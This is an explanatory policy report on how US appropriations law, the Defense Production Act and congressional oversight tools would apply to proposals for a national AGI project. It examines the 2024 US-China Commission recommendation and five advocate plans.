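# Congressional Authorization, Funding, Reporting and Expiry Provisions in Proposals for a US National AGI Project

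## What must Congress do before a government AGI project can spend money?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual work. A national AGI project is a program in which the US government builds AGI itself or directs and funds companies to build it for the government. The idea entered official discussion in 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot make law, called for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Several authors have since published blueprints for how to organize such a project.

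Congress would have to fund the project whichever proposal a president adopted. Most of the control Congress could exercise therefore rests on ordinary budget law, which applies to secret weapons programs as well as to highways.

### What form the project could take

The government could run its own laboratory, as the Department of Energy does through a contractor at Los Alamos, with federal buildings and staff cleared for secret work. It could sign contracts with AI companies and leave the work on their premises. Or it could merge the companies' research teams and computers into one effort, perhaps taking ownership stakes in the companies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, places a single project under direct government control at the extreme end of the range of possible government involvement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid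 Extinction*, define their "US National Project" by its aim, which is for the government to race to develop advanced AI and establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. They think the risks of that course are unacceptable.

The project's form determines which laws apply. Contracts are the easiest to start, since agencies sign them routinely. A merged effort would raise questions about public ownership that Congress has only begun to consider. In June 2026, a Senate defense panel proposed limits on the Pentagon's direct equity investments, an oversight board, and required briefings, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*.

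### One dollar, from authorization to payment

Article I of the Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, publishes the standard manual on this requirement, *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016). According to the manual, only Congress can give an agency authority to commit public funds, and an agency cannot create that authority by regulation or custom. The manual's example is a railroad that sued in 1920 for the cost of carrying army officers' private horses. The railroad argued that the War Department customarily paid such bills, but the department could not pay because no statute allowed it.

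Before a government AGI project can spend money on renting chips to train a model, Congress usually passes an authorization, a law that creates a program or allows it to operate, usually without providing money. For defense programs, this is the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Graduate School USA's *Statutory Directives and the Rules That Govern Federal Appropriations* lists as a core principle that an authorization does not by itself allow spending.

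An agency can usually spend appropriated money even if Congress has not passed an authorization first, because the requirement to authorize first comes mostly from House and Senate rules. Intelligence agencies are an exception. Section 504 of the National Security Act of 1947 generally allows them to spend only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized. But Congress can waive this requirement with a short provision, as it did in section 113 of the stopgap spending law now in force, printed in the Congressional Record (2026).

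Congress next passes an appropriation, a law that lets an agency commit and spend money for a stated purpose and period, up to a stated amount. GAO explains that an appropriation is a legal permission, not a sum set aside in the Treasury. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, then releases this permission to agencies in portions, a step called apportionment.

The agency creates an obligation, a legally binding commitment to pay, when its contracting officer signs the contract for the chips. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2006) treats obligation as the central concept of appropriations law because the agency must charge each obligation to an appropriation that fits it in purpose, time and amount. The agency "liquidates" the obligation when it pays, often much later.

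Congress has the most control over spending before the government signs a contract, because after that the United States owes the money. The clearest example is contract authority, a power Congress sometimes grants to sign contracts before any appropriation exists to pay for them. GAO observes that Congress then has little practical choice but to provide the money. If Congress refused, the contractor would most likely win in court. If an AGI project had contract authority to buy several years' worth of chips, the later votes to pay for them would be close to a formality.

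The Antideficiency Act bars officials from committing or spending more than an appropriation provides, and from committing the government before an appropriation exists, unless another law allows it. A knowing and willful violation is a crime carrying up to two years in prison, though prosecutors have apparently never used the penalty. In practice, the sanctions are discipline and embarrassment. An agency must report each violation to the president and Congress, and GAO rules on suspected ones. The manager of an AGI project therefore could not contract for more computing than the account will cover, even if they believed a rival was months ahead.

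### How long the money lasts

Each appropriation has a period during which the agency may make new commitments, by default one fiscal year ending on September 30. The Senate Appropriations Committee's November 2026 draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), would provide about $56 billion for Army personnel on these terms, and whatever the Army had not committed by September 30, 2027 would lapse. Multiyear funds last for a longer stated period; Pentagon research money normally runs for two years and most procurement money for three. No-year funds have no end date. They usually "remain available until expended", the wording that the stopgap law applies to $21.4 million in relief for the Northern Mariana Islands.

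These dates limit when an agency can make new commitments. After the period ends, the agency normally has five more years to pay what it already owes before the account closes. Congress can extend that deadline. Section 149 of the stopgap lets the Federal Transit Administration keep paying until the end of fiscal 2031 on grants it committed between 2018 and 2021. An expired appropriation is therefore weak evidence that the work it funded has stopped.

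One-year money brings a program's managers back to Congress every year, which is good for control and bad for building anything that takes longer than a year, such as a large data center. No-year money has the opposite merits. (A multiyear contract, one contract that buys several years of needs, is a separate device from multiyear funds, and an agency can have either without the other.)

All this depends on Congress passing its annual spending bills, which it often fails to do. As of early September 2026, the president had signed none of the twelve for fiscal 2027, according to the American Public Power Association. Congress instead passed a continuing resolution, a stopgap that mostly continues the previous year's spending. The vote was 90–6 in the Senate and 370–48 in the House (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The president signed the resolution on September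 2, and it runs to December 11, 2026.

Sections 102 and 104 of the fiscal 2027 continuing resolution forbid agencies to use its money to begin a project that had no funds or other authority in fiscal 2026. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists both sections among the standard provisions of such laws, so the next continuing resolution would very likely contain them too. Congress made an exception in this one for up to $2.85 billion in defense procurement money for "National Security Systems", and a Congress that favored an AGI project could quickly add a similar exception.

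### How secret spending works

Secret programs go through the same sequence, but most of the details are not public. One bill covers both the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* puts the total for fiscal 2027 at nearly $1.1 trillion. The public text gives large sums under broad headings. In a separate classified annex, the committees list secret programs with their amounts and conditions. Members of Congress can read the annex in secure rooms.

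Whether an annex is legally binding depends on how the act is drafted. The public text of the annual intelligence authorization acts refers to a classified schedule of amounts, which gives the schedule the force of law. Without such a reference, an annex is only an instruction from a committee. Agencies generally obey it because the same committees will write next year's bill, but a court would not enforce it. The Constitution also requires a regular published account of public spending, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether secret appropriations comply. In *United States v. Richardson* (1974), the Court held that a taxpayer had no standing to sue over the CIA's budget.

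A special access program is a classified program that limits access more tightly than its classification level alone requires. Officials approve each person individually and keep a list, so a top secret clearance is not enough. Only a few senior officials can create one, including the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence, and they must find that the ordinary rules would not give enough protection. The government acknowledges that some of these programs exist and keeps the existence of others secret. An AGI project would be an obvious candidate because it would be so damaging if a foreign intelligence service stole the trained model. The designation does not provide funding, so Congress must still appropriate money for the project, even if its existence is secret.

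### Auditors and expiry dates

An inspector general audits and investigates an agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Most large departments have one. An inspector general can oversee a secret project only as far as they have access to it.

GAO, which is outside the executive branch, audits programs at the request of congressional committees and issues legal decisions on whether agencies have spent money lawfully.

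A sunset clause ends a power, program or body on a set date unless Congress renews it. Supporters therefore need a majority to keep an expiring program, whereas a permanent one continues unless its opponents find a majority to stop it and, usually, a president willing to sign.

### Starting without a dedicated law

A president could start an AGI project without a law that names it. Agencies already hold appropriations for AI research, many of them broadly worded, and officials can direct that money toward a new priority. An early AGI project could look on paper like a larger version of research that Congress had already funded. Officials can also reprogram funds, which means shifting them within one account. This generally requires no statute, although the appropriations committees expect notice and often insist on approving large shifts. A transfer between accounts does require a statute.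 The annual defense appropriations acts provide that authority, capped in recent years at several billion dollars and typically limited to unforeseen military needs that Congress has not already refused to fund.

The other obvious route is the Defense Production Act of 1950. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I of the Act allows the president to make companies accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand the supply of goods needed for national defense. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that, on a literal reading of the Act, the government could claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that people dispute whether this is feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

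Title I lets the government have its orders filled first, but the government still has to pay for them. The Act also doesn't allow it to take over a company. Congress let the original power to requisition property expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without statutory authority.

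Title III does come with money, and recent practice shows that a president has wide discretion over how to use it. In July 2025 Congress appropriated $1 billion for purchases under the Act, available until September 30, 2027, without further direction in the law. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that President Trump then signed determinations that natural gas capacity and grid equipment were essential to national defense, after which the Energy Department put money into a gas pipeline, transmission lines, coal plants and a coal export terminal. A determination about AI computing could presumably have allowed spending from the same account. The stopgap's bar on new projects would not have prevented this, because it covers only money that the stopgap itself provides.

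But $1 billion is not much for this purpose, and the awards that Roll Call lists already total as much as $592 million. Purchases and subsidies above $50 million to fix any one industrial shortfall also need an act of Congress, unless the president waives that limit in a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act's fund may carry over no more than $750 million in uncommitted money from year to year. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in funding under the Act for fiscal 2027, which is far more than $1 billion, but only Congress can grant it.

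The Act is still in force in early December 2026 but is also close to expiring. Section 2004 of the stopgap extends it only to December 11, when the stopgap itself expires. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals by Congress, which has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot issue new priority contracts during a lapse, though they can arguably still place priority orders under contracts they have already awarded.

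A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 30, 2031. The Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill. The House bill would make spending easier by raising the carryover limit to $2 billion and no longer requiring an act of Congress for purchases above the threshold. It would also limit the use of Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. Because presidents can declare national emergencies, this limit would add a step but do little to stop them from using Title I.

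The president could probably use existing powers to take an AGI project through its first contracts and perhaps its first year, but not much further. For example, a data center built with military construction money generally needs its own authorization. The stopgap contains a special clause (section 146) just to permit some unauthorized military housing in San Antonio. Eventually the president would have to ask for an appropriation. By then the project would have signed contracts and a working staff, so Congress would be voting on whether to stop a project already under way.

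### Five questions for every proposal

The budget process gives Congress several places to control a national AGI project, and a blueprint's author can use any of them, reject them or leave them out. Leaving a tool out is not the same as rejecting it. The questions are:

1. Who authorizes the project: Congress in a dedicated law, or the president under existing powers?
2. How long does its money last, and how far ahead may officials commit it?
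3. What must the project report, to which members of Congress, and how soon?
4. What ends it: a date, a vote, a finding that it has become too dangerous, or only the end of its funding?
5. Who can inspect it from outside its own chain of command, and can they see the classified parts?

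## What did the US-China Commission recommend in 2024?

On November 19, 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress create and fund a Manhattan Project-style program to acquire AGI. The recommendation is about 130 words long.

Congress set up the Commission in October 2000, as it was opening trade with China, to monitor the results. The Commission is part of the legislative branch, and the law requires it to investigate what the economic relationship with China means for US national security and to recommend laws and administrative action. The leaders of both parties in Congress choose its 12 members. Senator Chuck Schumer appointed Mike Kuiken, his former national security adviser, who proposed the AGI program.

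The Commission cannot introduce a bill, and no committee has to vote on its ideas. It works by persuasion, and sometimes that succeeds. In ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, Kuiken traces the BIOSECURE Act, a measure against Chinese biotechnology companies, to a Commission idea. The Commission's second key recommendation in 2024 was to end the duty exemption for imported packages worth less than $800, and Congress repealed the exemption in July 2025, with effect from 2027. (Many members already wanted that, so the Commission can claim only part of the credit.)

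All 12 commissioners voted to approve the 2024 report, but they voted on it as a whole. The result therefore does not show that each commissioner would have backed the AGI program on its own.

### The text, clause by clause

The Commission asked Congress to "establish and fund" the program, which in budget terms means both an authorization and an appropriation. A program created by a president acting alone under existing powers would not satisfy that wording.

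The program's purpose would be "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The Commission defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Those are two different standards, since a system could equal a competent professional at everything and still fall short of the best mathematician alive. The definition matters because the program would need a test for when it has succeeded. The printed summary uses the word "surpass", while USCC's *Recommendations* page and a quotation in the trade publication MeriTalk use "usurp".

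The Commission then listed two measures "among" those it wanted, so the list is not exhaustive. One was to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with "associated funding" for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". The government would therefore hire companies, though the text does not rule out a federal laboratory as well.

"Multiyear contracting authority" most naturally means permission to sign multiyear contracts, but it could also mean contract authority, the power to sign contracts before Congress has appropriated any money for them. The mention of associated funding suggests the first meaning, but an agency's lawyers could cite the word "broad" to argue for the second.

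The commission also recommended that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", so that the AGI project would have national priority.

### What a DX rating does to an order book

The Defense Priorities and Allocations System, the Commerce Department regulation that implements Title I of the Defense Production Act, sets the priority of a supplier's orders. Most military purchases carry a DO rating, which places them ahead of ordinary commercial orders. A DX rating places an order ahead of both. The secretary or deputy secretary of defense decides which programs receive a DX rating. Few do, and the Trident nuclear missile is a longstanding example.

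A supplier generally has to accept a rated order for goods it normally sells, and it may not charge extra. It must rearrange its production if it could not otherwise deliver on time. Suppose a company makes 1,000 AI processors a week and has promised 800 to a cloud provider and 200 to the Air Force under a DO rating. If a DX order then arrives for 600 a week, the company must fill that order first and the Air Force's next, which leaves 200 processors for the cloud provider. When the company buys memory chips for the DX order, it passes the rating on, and the memory maker has to reprioritize its own customers' orders. The Defense Production Act protects suppliers from damages claims by customers whose orders they delay as a result.

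A rating does not bind factories abroad, which is a serious gap for this purpose. In the chapter behind its recommendation, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the Commission observed that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made nearly all of the advanced chips that US firms design.

The recommendation also refers broadly to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem," whereas the Pentagon normally gives DX to a named program. The rating works because few programs have it. DX orders have no priority over one another, so rating the processors, memory, transformers and cooling equipment for every AI data center would leave suppliers with a long queue of equally urgent orders, including those for Trident parts. If the Pentagon instead rated only the government's own project, the customers losing chips would mostly be the AI and cloud companies that the Commission wanted to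 hire.

The secretary of defense could grant the rating without a new law while the Defense Production Act remains in force. The Commission asked Congress to direct the secretary to grant it, which would have removed the secretary's discretion to refuse.

### Five questions, one clear answer

The Commission clearly answered the question of who authorizes the project: Congress does, in a dedicated law.

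The Commission wanted commitments lasting several years but did not specify an amount of money, a limit on how far ahead officials could commit, or a period for the appropriation. Multiyear contracts do not require multiyear funds, so the contracting clause does not determine how often the project would have to return to Congress.

The Commission did not specify a lead agency, any report to Congress, a sunset, a role for an inspector general or a termination vote (a vote, provided for in advance, by which Congress can end a program early). The recommendation mentions the secretary of defense only as the official who assigns priority. The chapter repeats the recommendation word for word, and its key findings and discussion of the AI race and chips do not add the missing terms.

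The recommendation comes closest to setting an end point with the word "acquiring", since a program could close once it had acquired AGI. But the contracting clause sets a different goal, "U.S. AGI leadership", which a country can pursue indefinitely.

### Was there a race?

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters when the report came out that countries that move first during rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Kuiken told Axios in February 2025 that it was critical for the United States to move first, and that most people would rather the US government had AGI than the Chinese government. Asked about losing control of such systems, he acknowledged risks "along the way" that people would have to confront. Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, was more worried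 about complacency than about light regulation.

The case for urgency depends partly on what China is doing, and the Commission's chapter is less alarming about that than its recommendation is. The Commission judged the two countries "neck-and-neck" across emerging technologies as a group, but put the United States ahead in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips. It cited an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips.

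The Chinese efforts the Commission described were real and expensive, but none was a program to build AGI. Beijing had a 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, state-led investment in semiconductors had passed $150 billion since 2014, and the 2024 "AI+" initiative aimed to spread AI through the economy. A government can want better chips, smarter factories and military AI without racing to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

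The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI and geopolitics, said on the day of the report's release that the Commission was urging a militarized race on "threadbare evidence". Later testimony supports that objection. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers were aiming to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a research paper by the Commission's own staff, similarly finds that China has gone "all in" on openly published models, whose wide adoption drives further improvement.

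Kuiken gave the best reply in the Axios interview. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time. He did not want to rely on intelligence agencies to discover that China was ahead, so in his view it was a mistake to wait for proof. Two months after the report, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled American investors and officials, which made his warning look reasonable. The commissioners also had classified briefings, and the Commission puts some of what it learns into a classified annex, so the public chapter may not contain all of its evidence.

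The reply supports preparing more than it supports racing. DeepSeek was a private company, and its success showed that Chinese engineers were closer than many Americans had thought, but it did not show that Beijing had an AGI program. If Congress assumes that China could surprise the United States, no finding about China could ever show that the US program had become unnecessary. Legislators who accepted Kuiken's reasoning would therefore have more need for a fixed date to reconsider the program, since events might never force them to.

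### What happened to the idea

Commissioners kept promoting the report on Capitol Hill in early 2025, but Congress has not created the program. In the ChinaTalk interview after the 2025 report, Kuiken listed several China-related laws and bills as examples of Congress's influence. None was an AGI bill, but he recalled the AGI recommendation with some pride, crediting fellow commissioners Cliff Sims and Helberg with working on it and saying the Commission had been well ahead of the curve.

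The executive branch's closest step was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump compared to the Manhattan Project. He began it by executive order in November 2025 without waiting for a dedicated law. The Energy Department leads the mission, which applies AI to scientific research and does not have AGI as its stated goal.

The published items in USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) do not renew the AGI program. The main national technology goal is "Quantum First", an effort to gain an advantage in quantum computing by 2030, and other items cover biotechnology, AI chips and manufacturing finance. One item on advanced technology competition with China is classified. When ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, asked whether it was another Manhattan Project, Kuiken referred him to the classified annex. The annex could contain an AGI proposal, but nothing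 public indicates that it does.

When USCC released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, Schriver was chair and Kuiken vice chair, so the idea still had its sponsor on the Commission. The report's technology chapters cover data and China's effort to control the whole chain of AI production, from chips to models. In August, Kuiken had told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation, according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), a Chinese news report on the interview.

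Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the main proposals among the 30 recommendations and mentions no AGI program. On AI, the Commission now wants independent security assessments of Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) before Americans use them in critical infrastructure and other sensitive settings. It also wants companies to certify that their exports of advanced AI chips to China do not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needs.

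The Commission has not publicly explained the change. One possible explanation is Schneider's, who told Kuiken that government action had proved unnecessary because "a few trillion dollars of global capitalism handled it". Private investment solved the funding problem but did not give the US government its own AGI capability, which Kuiken had told Axios he wanted.

### Does the silence on oversight matter?

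Because the Commission was writing a recommendation rather than a bill, it could reasonably have expected congressional committees to add reporting duties and audit provisions, as they do for most large defense programs. A project inside the Defense or Energy Department would also come under that department's inspector general unless Congress arranged otherwise. The other recommendations in the 2024 report offer a way to check whether the Commission omitted reporting and audit provisions simply as a matter of style.

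| Recommendation in the 2024 report | Terms the Commission attached |
|---|---|
| Export licenses involving blacklisted companies | Details to congressional committees within 30 days of each approval |
| Review of the US-Mexico-Canada trade agreement | Report within 90 days |
| Signs that China is preparing for conflict | Classified assessment within 180 days and a briefing to Congress |
| Chinese military command and surveillance systems | Classified report within 60 days, then delivery to committees within 60 more |
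| New office to control US investment in China | Dedicated staff and appropriated money; no report to Congress |
| New aid fund for Taiwan's diplomatic partners | No country to receive more than 15 percent of a year's money |
| AGI program | No reporting, spending limit or end date |

None of the 32 recommendations includes an expiry date. Most of the deadlines apply to studies, whose purpose is to produce a report. When the Commission proposed a new office or fund, it usually left out reporting to Congress. It treated the AGI program much like its other proposals, so the lack of an expiry date or reporting requirement is poor evidence that the commissioners opposed oversight.

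The Commission did ask for congressional oversight in other recommendations. One would create a continuing duty to inform Congress about export licenses, and another calls for the executive branch to be more accountable to Congress on trade with China. The Commission also wanted safety to be a top priority in commercial space and asked GAO to investigate safety testing of Chinese consumer products, but it did not ask anyone to test the AGI that its proposed program would build.

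The Commission's later reports make brevity a weaker excuse for the details missing from its 2024 recommendation. In 2025 it proposed a government body to finance domestic industry and suggested that the four party leaders in Congress appoint its board. Radio Free Asia reported that in 2026 the Commission recommended that permission to use Chinese open-weight models in sensitive settings should expire after a limited time, similar to a sunset clause.

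The omission matters most because the Commission did include long contracts and top priority for supplies. Both help a project move quickly, and long contracts also make it costly for a later Congress to stop. A committee that turned the recommendation directly into law would enact those terms and would have to devise the safeguards itself. The Commission also did not leave all the details to Congress. When Axios asked what the project would involve, Kuiken said it would need contracts with AI companies and added, "We sort of left that to the executive branch."

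## What do plans that favour a national AGI project say about Congress?

Between June 2024 and July 2025, advocates published five plans for the kind of project that the Commission left others to design. All five would depend on money from Congress, but only two mention this.

*Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a six-page memo from January 2025, is the plan written most directly for a president. Its online title is *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. It comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The memo calls for several parallel "moonshot" programs to acquire AGI for national security, and for a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region.

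In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen and Craig Martell prefer the Apollo program as a model because it was public and civilian. Chessen is a former diplomat now at RAND, and Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. The economist Sebastien Laye instead takes the crash program for Covid-19 vaccines as his model in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). Under his plan, the government would set benchmarks, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power and protect private laboratories from spies.

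The oldest of the five is by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner (2024), in *IV. The Project*, predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily, and argued that no other option was sane. The fullest plan is by Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report from their firm, Gladstone AI, which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. (Superintelligence here means AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks.)

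| Plan | Who authorizes it | Money | Reports | What ends it | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Not stated; programs answer to the president | "Funding vehicles" and an infrastructure bank | Not stated | Six-month limit on a steering committee only | Not stated |
| Chessen and Martell | Not stated | No budget of its own | Public program; no reports to Congress specified | Not stated | Not stated |
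| Laye | Not stated | Government funds "a few" projects | Government manages public disclosures | Not stated | Not stated |
| Aschenbrenner | Congress "likely" involved; Senate confirms key officials | Trillions from Congress | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harris and Harris | Congress must agree to major funding | Private investors plus no-year money | Staff have a duty to report problems; recipient not stated | Power to halt if security, control or oversight fails | Oversight team with direct access to researchers |

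None of the five plans rejects oversight by Congress. A memo to a president's advisers concentrates on what a president can do, and a newspaper column has little room for audit provisions. But most of the five say who would run the project or how to pay for it, and those choices would affect Congress whether or not the writers had it in mind.

### Answering to the president

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted programs "accountable to the President with ambitious timelines". The president's AI czar would oversee the military cluster and a general would lead it. A six-month steering committee would report directly to the president, and a small team of technology strategists would report to the vice president's office.

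Congress has less oversight of the White House than of a department. The Senate does not confirm a president's policy czars, presidents of both parties have claimed that their closest advisers do not have to testify, and the White House has no inspector general. The general is a partial exception, because the Senate votes on every promotion to general and separately on appointments to three- and four-star posts, and a cluster on a military base would fall under the Pentagon inspector general's jurisdiction. So Congress could learn a good deal about how the cluster was being built, but much less about why the White House had decided to train a particular model.

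Aschenbrenner writes in a footnote that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project (a few congressional leaders did eventually learn of it). He says the country probably should not repeat that, and suggests Senate confirmation for the AGI project's key officials. Congress would first have to create the posts by law. Senators could then question the nominees in public or behind closed doors, and could refuse to vote until the administration promised regular briefings. But the House would have no part in confirmation, and the Senate's influence would be strongest at the time of the vote. After that, only the president could easily remove the official.

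Harris and Harris would probably put the project under the Energy Department. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including some in government, did not think the government would run such a project well from day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the government's role to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control, and the chain of command. Monitors would talk constantly to the researchers, because some companies use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Project staff would have whistleblower protection.

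These safeguards are more practical than those in the other four plans. They would also help Congress if the overseers worked for it or had to report their findings to it. Harris and Harris want the project to be ultimately responsible to elected representatives, but they list how to achieve this among the questions its designers must answer. They compare this arrangement to civilian command of the military, which runs through the president. A month later, Barnett and Scher, who oppose a national project, still listed the legal routes to one as an open research question.

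### What an infrastructure bank would do to the yearly vote

The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted "funding vehicle(s)" to fully support its Manhattan-style programs, but gave no details. It was more specific about a national infrastructure bank, modeled on the Export-Import Bank, the government's development finance corporation or a sovereign wealth fund. The bank would make cheap loans, guarantee private loans and buy equity in large AGI infrastructure projects. One of the bank's stated purposes was to reduce reliance on "limited federal funds".

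Such a bank would weaken Congress's annual control because of how the government budgets for loans. Under the Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990, Congress generally appropriates only what officials expect a loan to cost the government over its life, after repayments. If they expect to lose 5 cents on each dollar, an appropriation of $1 billion supports $20 billion in loans for data centers and power plants. If they expect interest and fees to cover the losses, the loans need no appropriation for that cost. The executive branch makes these estimates itself, so an optimistic forecast of AI data center defaults would let the same appropriation support more loans.

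By contrast, the government usually needs an appropriation for the full price of an equity stake. Over time, a sovereign wealth fund could avoid new appropriations by reinvesting its profits. Agencies ordinarily have to hand the money they receive to the Treasury, so the fund would need a law that let it keep those profits.

Congress would also have to pass the bank's charter, which could set a lending ceiling and an expiry date and require Senate confirmation of the bank's directors. The Export-Import Bank's charter does all three. That bank could make no new loans for five months in 2015 because Congress had let its charter lapse, and it could not approve large deals for most of the next four years because it had too few confirmed directors. Congress would therefore have real power over a bank for AGI infrastructure, but it would exercise much of that power when it wrote or renewed the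 charter, and those occasions could be several years apart.

The bank would be less useful to a secret project than to a commercial one, because borrowers have to repay loans from revenue. A data center that rents computing power to businesses has many customers, while a cluster on a military base that trains models for the government has only the government, which would pay with appropriated money. The bank could therefore help finish construction before the appropriations committees had approved much money, but the project would still need their funding to operate.

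### Investors, and money that does not expire

Harris and Harris say that any major government funding would need Congress's "buy-in", but they doubt that Congress could pay for everything. They cite a forecast that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. They expect a secure national project to cost significantly more than that per year. Chessen and Martell put the historical models, the Manhattan Project and Apollo, at about 0.4 percent of GDP a year each, or $100 billion today, although that share is closer to each program's most expensive year than to its average.

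Harris and Harris propose that private investors keep paying to make the AI more capable. In return, the investors would share the profits from any models that the project could sell securely, and might get tax breaks. The government would pay for security, oversight, and research on controlling the AI, because investors have too little incentive to fund them.

This division would make it awkward for Congress to restrain the project by withholding funds, as it normally does with a program. A funding cut would first stop the work of the guards, control researchers and overseers, while investors kept paying for the training runs. To slow the project safely, Congress would need another tool, such as a law that forbids new training runs whenever the safeguards are not working.

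For the government's share, Harris and Harris recommend no-year money, because they say a superintelligence project could not withstand yearly funding freezes under continuing resolutions. They admit that such money is hard to get because Congress gives up some of its power over a budget by granting it. This is the clearest request in the five plans for Congress to accept less control.

No-year money would only partly protect the project from funding delays, because a stopgap spending bill would still limit most new money. To get through a long delay without slowing down, the project would need a large reserve, which would give it less reason to answer questions from the committees that fund it.

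Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked these and other forecasts in May 2026 and found that Congress had not appropriated trillions and the AI companies had not merged, though some of the forecasts extend to 2027 and 2028. A 2025 forecasting workshop with six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts was more cautious. Its report, *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), names budget limits as an obstacle to large AI appropriations and suggests that the government would prefer less coercive options that let it draw on private talent. Laye used the workshop to argue that a second Manhattan Project was not feasible, and so proposed a lighter partnership.

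### Can openness replace formal oversight?

Chessen and Martell mention Congress only when they describe the Commission's recommendation, but they care more about accountability than that suggests. They argue that democracy depends on spreading power out and that a secret, centralized AGI program would put it in the hands of a few. They also think secrecy would reduce public trust in the technology. They cite nuclear power as a warning, which they say lost public trust through its association with weapons and fear of radiation, despite causing only 11 deaths in the United States over 70 years.

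Making the project's budget, contracts and test results public would provide some of the scrutiny expected from formal oversight. Every member of Congress could read them, including those who sit on no intelligence or defense committee. Outside scientists could check the results, and reporters could find the people who disagree with them. In a secret program, oversight is left to a few members and their cleared staff, who may have nobody independent to ask.

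But openness doesn't enable anyone to force an agency to release a document it has withheld or to change course. Unless a law required publication, a later president could also easily reverse the openness by moving the most capable models into a classified program and leaving the public program with the education and health projects.

Chessen and Martell's program would need secrecy from the start. They expect leading models to become critical national assets that need protection from theft, and they want the program to include defense applications and tests for national security threats. An error or abuse in these areas could do the most damage, and the public would see little of this work. NASA, which they take as their model for the program, was founded by statute and asked Congress for money every year, so Apollo did not rely on openness alone.

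Parts of their plan would probably require legislation anyway. For example, they want a federal approach to AI data instead of differing state rules, and federal agencies generally cannot override state law without authority from Congress. The same bill could also create reporting duties and an inspector for the classified work.

Laye makes "public disclosures" one of the government's tasks in managing the project. Officials would decide how much to publish about their own work, and that could be a great deal or very little.

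### The case for speed

Aschenbrenner argues for a short chain of command by imagining a year in which the situation changes every week. Tests of whether the next model is safe give ambiguous results, and the project's leaders consider delaying its training by three months. Then they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He wants an established government chain of command to make such decisions because he does not believe ordinary regulation could cope with them. He thinks this power would still be checked, since courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US military for a very long time. He contrasts this record with the special governance structures of AI companies, which he says collapsed the first time they were tested.

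The Special Competitive Studies Project adds that China is better organized for the competition. It names two institutes, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, as national programs that openly aim to achieve AGI. This is more specific than anything in the Commission's chapter. But an institute with that aim falls far short of a state crash program, and the memo doesn't give either institute's budget or computing power.

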